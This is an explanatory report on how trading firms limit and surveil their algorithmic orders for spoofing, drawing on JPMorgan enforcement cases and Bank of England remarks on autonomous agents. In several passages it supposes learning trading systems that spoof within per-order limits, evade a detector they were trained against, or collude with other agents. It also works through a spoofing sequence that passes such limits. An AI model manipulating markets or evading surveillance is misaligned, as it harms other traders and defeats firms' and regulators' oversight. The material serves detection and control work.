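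Stopping half of a pair of trades can be worse than stopping neither. The PRA describes an earlier Citigroup incident, from May 2018, in which the firm meant to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares for a client at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two, and got an order for 2 million shares into the closing auction with no price limit and no matching sale. The price rose and then fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million even though the exchange's limit had worked as intended. A kill switch therefore needs to track which positions hedge each other, or at least show the person pressing it what will be left unhedged.

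### Why spoofing passes the limits

None of these controls would necessarily stop the false bid from the first section. Here is the whole sequence, checked against the limits for the $10 share:

| Message | Distance from $10.00 | Shares | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bid for 2,400 shares at $9.98 | 0.2% | 2,400 | $23,952 | Passes |
| Sell 200 shares at $10.00 | 0% | 200 | $2,000 | Passes |
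| Cancel the bid | – | – | – | Passes |

Three messages are far below the limit of 50 a second. If the system repeats the sequence twice a minute, it makes two sales a minute, against a limit of 20 trades. At $2 a round, this totals $1,560 in a day.

Lowering the volume limit to 600 shares wouldn't help much, because the system could enter four bids of 600 instead, for a total of nine messages. A cap on all the shares a system has waiting on one side, like the one Nandi and colleagues tested, would stop the 2,400-share version, but it still allows smaller false orders and can ruin an honest market maker if it is too tight. The firm also can't block the suspicious cancellation, because that would leave it with an order it doesn't want. The bid, the sale and the cancellation are each acceptable alone, so the firm needs surveillance across many orders to find the pattern.

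### The Bank of England on autonomous agents

A person could catch the false bid by approving every order, but this would be impractical for most firms. At ten seconds each, 10,000 orders a day would take about 28 hours to review. Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that it probably won't be realistic for a person to check everything an agent does, and that more sophisticated governance may be necessary. Wallstreetcn's *英国央行官员称AI模型犹如会说谎的青少年，智能体兴起或引发市场崩盘*, a Chinese news report on the same event, says she also said that a human must be responsible for the model. People would then set the limits, answer for the results and decide when to restart, while software checked the individual orders.

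Breeden also raised the possibility of market-wide guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a crash. The Bank is exploring this idea but has not proposed it. Its main tool so far is Project Logos, which Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes as simulated markets in which AI agents act as portfolio managers. The Bank runs the project with the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, and Breeden named Germany's central bank as another partner. The aim is to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding, where many agents make the same trade at once.

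A market-wide kill switch would be much harder to design than one for a single firm. To stop only AI systems, exchanges would need to know which orders came from them. Stopping every automated market maker could empty the order book just when people most wanted to trade, and traders who expected a halt might rush to sell before it.

Jonathan Hall, the Financial Policy Committee member who had suggested keeping deep learning away from order placement, warned in November 2026 that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). He had already warned about collusion and volatility in 2024. In October 2025, he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). The statements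 are compatible because the warnings are about what agents could do once firms give them more authority.

The committee's own view in late November was similar. Business Quarter reports that the committee still considered the use of AI agents in systemically important functions limited, but wanted safeguards to grow along with the agents' authority. In the Bank's October survey, which covered all kinds of financial work, 46% of the firms that answered in full had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control single agents and groups of agents.

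Because each firm sets its own pre-trade controls, they limit one firm's orders better than the combined orders of many firms. If a hundred firms' systems react to the same false headline by selling 2,000 shares each, every firm stays within a 3,000-share limit, but the market has to absorb 200,000 shares.

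## Watching the firm's own orders for manipulation

Surveillance examines whole sequences of orders, such as the false bid, the sale and the cancellation, usually after the trading has taken place.

EU and British law require investment firms to run an automated system that checks all their orders and trades, including their clients', for signs of manipulation (Article 13 of RTS 6, in the chapter on *Resilience of Trading Systems*, 2020). The system must be able to replay past trading and produce usable alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of the next trading day if people do part of the work.

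At two rounds a minute, the spoofing system from the first section would repeat its tactic 780 times in a trading day before anyone had to receive an alert. The European Commission also requires real-time monitoring for disorderly trading, but not for manipulation. A firm can still calculate its manipulation measures during the day, and it has good reason to if its system learns continuously.

The main US counterpart for futures, the CFTC's Regulation 166.3, is much more general. It requires firms registered with the agency to supervise their business diligently and sets no deadline for alerts. The OCC (2024), the federal supervisor of national banks, expects them to monitor the market conduct of their traders and clients.

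### Joining the records

The firm first records every order, change, cancellation and trade in one chronological log. Each entry needs to show the strategy, the model version, the person responsible, and the best bid and offer at that moment. The log should also include the firm's positions, because manipulating one product can make a position in another more profitable.

RTS 6 requires firms to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is behind each order. But the law firm Linklaters points out that the rules mention strategies in connection with surveillance without specifying what makes one strategy distinct from another. A firm that checks each strategy alone could miss a false bid from one program that helps another program sell, so it should also check the combined orders of each owner and of the whole firm.

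Next, a program cuts the record into sequences. It is better to start from each trade and collect every order the firm had open on the other side at that moment than to group orders entered close together, because related orders can be entered minutes apart. The CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)* (2020) against JPMorgan describes a trader who bid for 10 Treasury note futures in February 2010 and waited over two and a half minutes before offering 1,000 contracts for sale. The trader bought the 10 contracts about a seventh of a second later and cancelled the large order within another second. A program that grouped only orders entered within a minute of each other would have separated the small bid from the large offer.

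### Four measures of a suspicious sequence

Surveillance programs can calculate these four measures for each sequence:

- **Imbalance:** the quantity the firm displayed on one side and cancelled, divided by the quantity it traded on the other.
- **Time to cancellation:** how long the cancelled order stood in the book.
- **Delay after the opposite trade:** how soon the cancellation followed that trade.
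- **Price movement:** how far the price moved in the firm's favour between the entry of the cancelled order and the opposite trade.

One of the CFTC's examples has enough detail to calculate all four. On 27 September 2011, a JPMorgan trader bid for 50 Treasury note futures at 129.578125. About three seconds later, at 2:03:57.635, the trader offered 3,000 contracts one price step higher. The bid began to trade at 2:03:57.671, and the trader cancelled the offer at 2:03:57.953.

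For comparison, an honest market maker might bid for 300 shares at $9.99 and offer 300 at $10.01. After 14 seconds, somebody buys all 300 offered shares. A twentieth of a second later, the market maker cancels its bid to enter a higher one at $10.00.

| Measure | JPMorgan trader | Honest market maker |
|---|---|---|
| Imbalance | 60 | 1 |
| Time to cancellation | 0.318 seconds | 14.05 seconds |
| Delay after the opposite trade | 0.282 seconds | 0.05 seconds |
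| Price movement | None: the bid traded at its original price | None: the offer traded at its original price |

The market maker looks *worse* on the third measure, because a fast program reacts to every trade quickly. The fourth doesn't separate the two at all. In the JPMorgan example, the large offer made somebody accept the existing bid, so the price didn't have to move for the trader to benefit. Paying the offer price instead would have cost about $780 more for the 50 contracts. (In the first section's invented example, the best bid did rise by a cent.)

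The firm should therefore look at the measures together, and at what happens next. The market maker replaced its bid with another at a price where it could well trade, which suggests that it still wanted to buy.

The result also depends on whether the program adds orders together and whether it counts their full or visible size. On 3 March 2014, the head of JPMorgan's precious metals desk offered five gold futures and then entered six bids for a total of 30 contracts. The average bid was the same size as the offer, so a comparison of single orders might have found nothing, but the total gives an imbalance of 6. In June 2015, another trader's real order was for 200 contracts and the false one for only 100. The real one was an iceberg order, which shows only part of its size, so other traders saw one contract on that side and 100 on the other. A program that compared full order sizes would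 have put the imbalance on the wrong side.

Fill rates over a longer period can support the evidence from one sequence. Patomak's *Spoofing Enforcement Cases and Steps to Protect Your Firm* reports that in a September 2025 CFTC case, the trader received fills on about 88% of the genuine orders, while only about 2% of the contracts in the spoof orders traded.

### Fixed thresholds and learned detectors

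The simplest detector is a set of thresholds. It might raise an alert when the imbalance is at least 5, the order stood for less than a second and the firm cancelled it within a second of the opposite trade. The reason for each alert is easy to understand, and the compliance officer can explain it to a regulator.

This rule would catch the 3,000-contract offer but miss the first of the six gold bids, which stood for at least 2.9 seconds. Raising the limit to three seconds would catch that bid but also flag many more honest orders.

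A learned detector can weigh the measures against each other, for example by accepting a longer time to cancellation when the imbalance is extreme. It can also find patterns that nobody has written a rule for. In 2019 the exchange operator Nasdaq introduced a deep-learning detector alongside its conventional systems. Nasdaq's machine-learning chief, Michael O'Rourke, said the method was "good at finding things that are very hard to describe" (Vanian, 2019, *A.I. vs. the wolves of Wall Street*). Nasdaq had tested it for a year, but O'Rourke said it was too early to calculate a meaningful error rate.

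A single firm may have no confirmed cases of manipulation to train a detector on, whereas an exchange has everybody's orders and some past cases. The firm can generate examples by running a hand-written spoofer in a market simulator, as Byrd did, but the detector may then learn to recognise that program rather than spoofing in general. A trading system trained against any detector may also learn to evade it.

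A firm should probably run both thresholds and a learned detector. The thresholds cover known patterns, and their results don't change when somebody retrains the detector. The detector can rank the thresholds' alerts and add its own, provided it shows the investigator which orders raised the score.

### Why most alerts are false

As with the filter for bad ticks, even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when manipulation is rare. Take a million sequences, 20 of them manipulative, and a detector that catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones. It flags about 20 manipulative sequences and 1,000 honest ones, so the share of alerts that are true is

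$$\frac{20\times 0.99}{20\times 0.99+999{,}980\times 0.001}\approx 1.9\%$$

At 15 minutes each, the alerts would take about 255 hours to review. An investigator who has dismissed 50 in a row may not look closely at the next one.

The firm can set a stricter threshold or add a second check. The error rates in the last two rows are invented:

| Method | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are true |
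|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Stricter threshold: catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 16 | 100 | 14% |
| Original detector, then a second check that keeps 90% of true alerts and 1% of false ones | 18 | 10 | 64% |

The good result in the last row holds only if the second check makes its errors independently of the detector. If both use cancellation times, the same busy market maker may trigger a false alarm in both.

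Grouping the alerts by strategy takes less work. Suppose the million sequences come equally from 50 strategies and all 20 manipulative ones come from the same strategy. Each strategy has about 20 false alerts, but this one also has about 20 real ones, for a total of about 40. If false alerts occur independently, their number typically varies by only 4 or 5 between strategies, so 40 stands out. A learning system that finds a profitable tactic will probably repeat it, which makes this kind of concentration more likely. Real strategies differ in how often they cancel orders, so the firm should compare each one with its own history and with similar strategies.

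RTS 6 requires a review at least once a year that considers both false alerts and missed manipulation. Missed cases are much harder to count. In the example, the detector misses about 0.2 manipulative sequences per million, so a random check of 10,000 unflagged sequences would almost certainly find none. The firm will learn more by planting known spoofing sequences, including ones rebuilt from enforcement orders, in a copy of its records and counting how many raise an alert.

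### Alerts that JPMorgan did not act on

In September 2020 JPMorgan agreed to pay $920.2 million over spoofing by its traders. The CFTC (2020) said this was the largest amount it had ever imposed. The total was made up of a $436.4 million penalty, $311.7 million in restitution for other traders' losses, and $172.0 million in gains that the bank gave up. JPMorgan neither admitted nor denied the findings, apart from any it admitted to other authorities.

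The CFTC found that traders on the precious metals and Treasury desks, including the heads of both, placed hundreds of thousands of false orders between 2008 and 2016. Some also traded metals futures to move prices in favour of the bank's barrier options, whose value depends on whether a price reaches a set level. A reviewer who saw only the futures trades would not have known why that level mattered.

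Better detection doesn't help much if the firm doesn't adequately investigate what it detects. Until 2014 JPMorgan's surveillance system could not effectively identify spoofing. The bank then began using a newer tool, but the spoofing continued for about two more years, despite internal alerts, questions from the CFTC and the exchange operator CME, and an allegation by one of the bank's own traders.

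JPMorgan later told the CFTC that it had hired hundreds of compliance officers and changed its alert settings in light of the case. It had also introduced independent quality checks on alerts, including those that investigators had not passed on to senior staff. These checks can find alerts that were dismissed carelessly, but not a sequence of orders that never raised an alert.

### Investigating a learning system

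An investigator should first replay the order book around the alert and check what else the firm was trading. RTS 6 requires this comparison with other relevant activity. The comparison may show that the system was not manipulating the market, for instance if the large order was a hedge that another desk no longer needed.

JPMorgan's traders left evidence of intent in their chats. One wrote that a colleague "just bid it up to" sell, and a salesperson replied to news of another such episode with "that worked!" A learning system usually leaves no such messages. But if the firm saved the model version and its inputs, it can put the system back in the same situation and change one thing, which no investigator can do with a person.

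To test the 2,400-share bid, the investigator could rerun the decision many times with 200 shares to sell and many times with none. If the system makes the bid only when it has shares to sell, the bid was probably there to help the sale. A trader who wanted 2,400 more shares would have less reason to bid for them while trying to sell 200. This test can mislead if the changed situation is unlike anything in the system's training data, so the investigator should also try 100, 300 and 400 shares.

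The firm can't stop a system for every alert, because 98% of them are false. It can stop a system when its alerts accumulate or when a first review finds no innocent explanation. The market maker in the release test earned about $1,050 a day, so a two-day halt would cost roughly $2,100, far less than the firm could lose if the system kept spoofing after a warning. The firm should also stop any other system that uses the same model.

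Restoring last month's version is safe only if that version doesn't behave the same way, which the firm can check by running it through the same sequences. If it does, the engineers have to change the reward or the permitted actions, retrain the system and repeat the release test. They should keep the original model and logs, because investigators and regulators will need them.

Surveillance staff must report possible breaches to the compliance function, which decides what to do and, where necessary, informs the exchange or sends the regulator a suspicious transaction and order report. The European Commission (2016) sets out the timing and contents of these reports. The reports also cover attempted manipulation, so a firm can't dismiss a false order on the grounds that it misled no one.

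Incomplete answers to a regulator can count against a firm. The CFTC found that some of JPMorgan's early responses had misled its investigators, and it considered both the bank's poor and good cooperation when it set the penalty.

### Orders that never reached JPMorgan's surveillance

When JPMorgan described its improved surveillance in the 2020 settlement, that surveillance was missing nearly all the orders on one US exchange. The bank discovered the problem in June 2021 while adding a new exchange to its systems. The CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)* (2024) found that more than 99% of order messages on that US exchange, billions in all, went unmonitored from 2014 to 2021. The surveillance had gaps of different sizes on at least 30 trading venues worldwide.

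According to JPMorgan, the missing messages on the US exchange came largely from three algorithmic trading firms with sponsored access, which lets a client send orders to an exchange through a bank's membership. If those firms relied on the bank to notice manipulation by their programs, they had almost no protection on that exchange.

JPMorgan had not configured some data feeds to deliver complete records to its surveillance tools. Its quarterly check for missing data left out feeds that came directly from exchanges, because staff had assumed that such a feed was a "golden source" and needed no testing. The exchanges' data may well have been accurate, but some records could still fail to reach the surveillance tools.

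Three regulators fined JPMorgan a total of $448.2 million. The OCC fined it $250 million, and Banking Dive reports that the Federal Reserve added $98.2 million. The CFTC (2024) imposed $200 million but credited half of that against the other two fines. JPMorgan admitted the CFTC's findings about the gaps and their causes, and said it had closed them by 2023. Lambert (2024), in *JP Morgan Fined for Trading Platform Surveillance Gaps*, notes that neither bank regulator cited direct harm to customers or actual misconduct. The OCC ended its order in March 2026 without explaining why, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Released From OCC Order Over Trading Surveillance Gaps* (2026).

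Comparing the number of messages the firm sent to an exchange with the number its surveillance system received, say 10 million against 90,000, should have exposed a gap of this size within a day. RTS 6 requires firms to compare their trading logs with records from exchanges, brokers and others as soon as practicable. The firm should make the comparison at the point where the detector reads the data, because messages can also disappear inside its own systems. Counting alerts isn't enough, because an exchange with no alerts may be free of manipulation or missing from the data.

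### What one firm cannot see

A firm with complete records can follow its own orders across exchanges, which a single exchange often can't do. In August 2025, according to Patomak, the SEC settled charges against a day trader who had spoofed thinly traded options. The false orders were often on different exchanges from the genuine ones, so each exchange had only half of the pattern. Haque (2026), in *Trading desks urged to bolster cross-market surveillance*, suggests that AI could help track abuse across instruments and venues.

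Other firms' orders are a bigger problem because market data rarely show who placed them. If a firm's system and a competitor's have learned to benefit from each other's false orders, each firm has only its own half of the evidence.

The firm has the records of all its own models, but their joint effect is still hard to judge because many of them will trade on opposite sides of a market at the same time by chance. If one model bids while another sells, the firm can test whether the bids appear more often when the second model has shares to sell. It should also check how the models are rewarded, because two models that are each rewarded for their own profit are less likely to learn to help each other than two that share a reward for the firm's total profit.

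Regulators can combine records from many firms, and some want to use AI to help. The FCA, the British regulator, receives 400 million order book messages a day, according to its *Composing the future*. In June, its chief executive said in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026) that it was exploring AI agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets. EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026) reports that by October it was also considering agents to help review cases, while leaving difficult judgements to people.

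The CFTC's plans look less advanced. Its chairman, Michael Selig, told Congress in April 2026 that the agency was using new tools, including AI, to monitor markets, but FedScoop's *AI helping downsized CFTC run smoother than ever, chairman claims* found only three uses in the agency's AI inventory. The industry body FIA puts the CFTC's full-time staff at 543, down from 708 at the end of fiscal 2024. In December, *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reported that agencies were using AI to monitor exposures and communication. These accounts describe plans and tools rather than results, so a firm has no basis for assuming that a regulator will catch what its own surveillance misses.

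### Whether a confirmed alert should become training data

A confirmed case of spoofing is dangerous training data for the trading system because a reward based on profit would teach the system to spoof again. The firm should flag the episode and keep it out of ordinary retraining. Engineers could include it with a penalty, but the system might then learn to avoid only that version of the tactic, and the engineers could no longer use the episode as an independent test.

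The detector benefits more because real cases are so scarce. But investigators look mainly at sequences that raised an alert, so a detector that learns only from their decisions gets better at finding the kinds of manipulation it already detects. The planted sequences can partly correct this.

A firm should be more cautious about training a detector on dismissed alerts than on confirmed ones. If JPMorgan had trained a detector on its investigators' decisions in 2015, the detector might have learned that spoofing by the bank's traders was normal. A second person should recheck a sample of dismissals before anyone uses them as examples of honest trading. The firm should also keep some confirmed cases out of all training so that it can test the next version of the detector on real manipulation.
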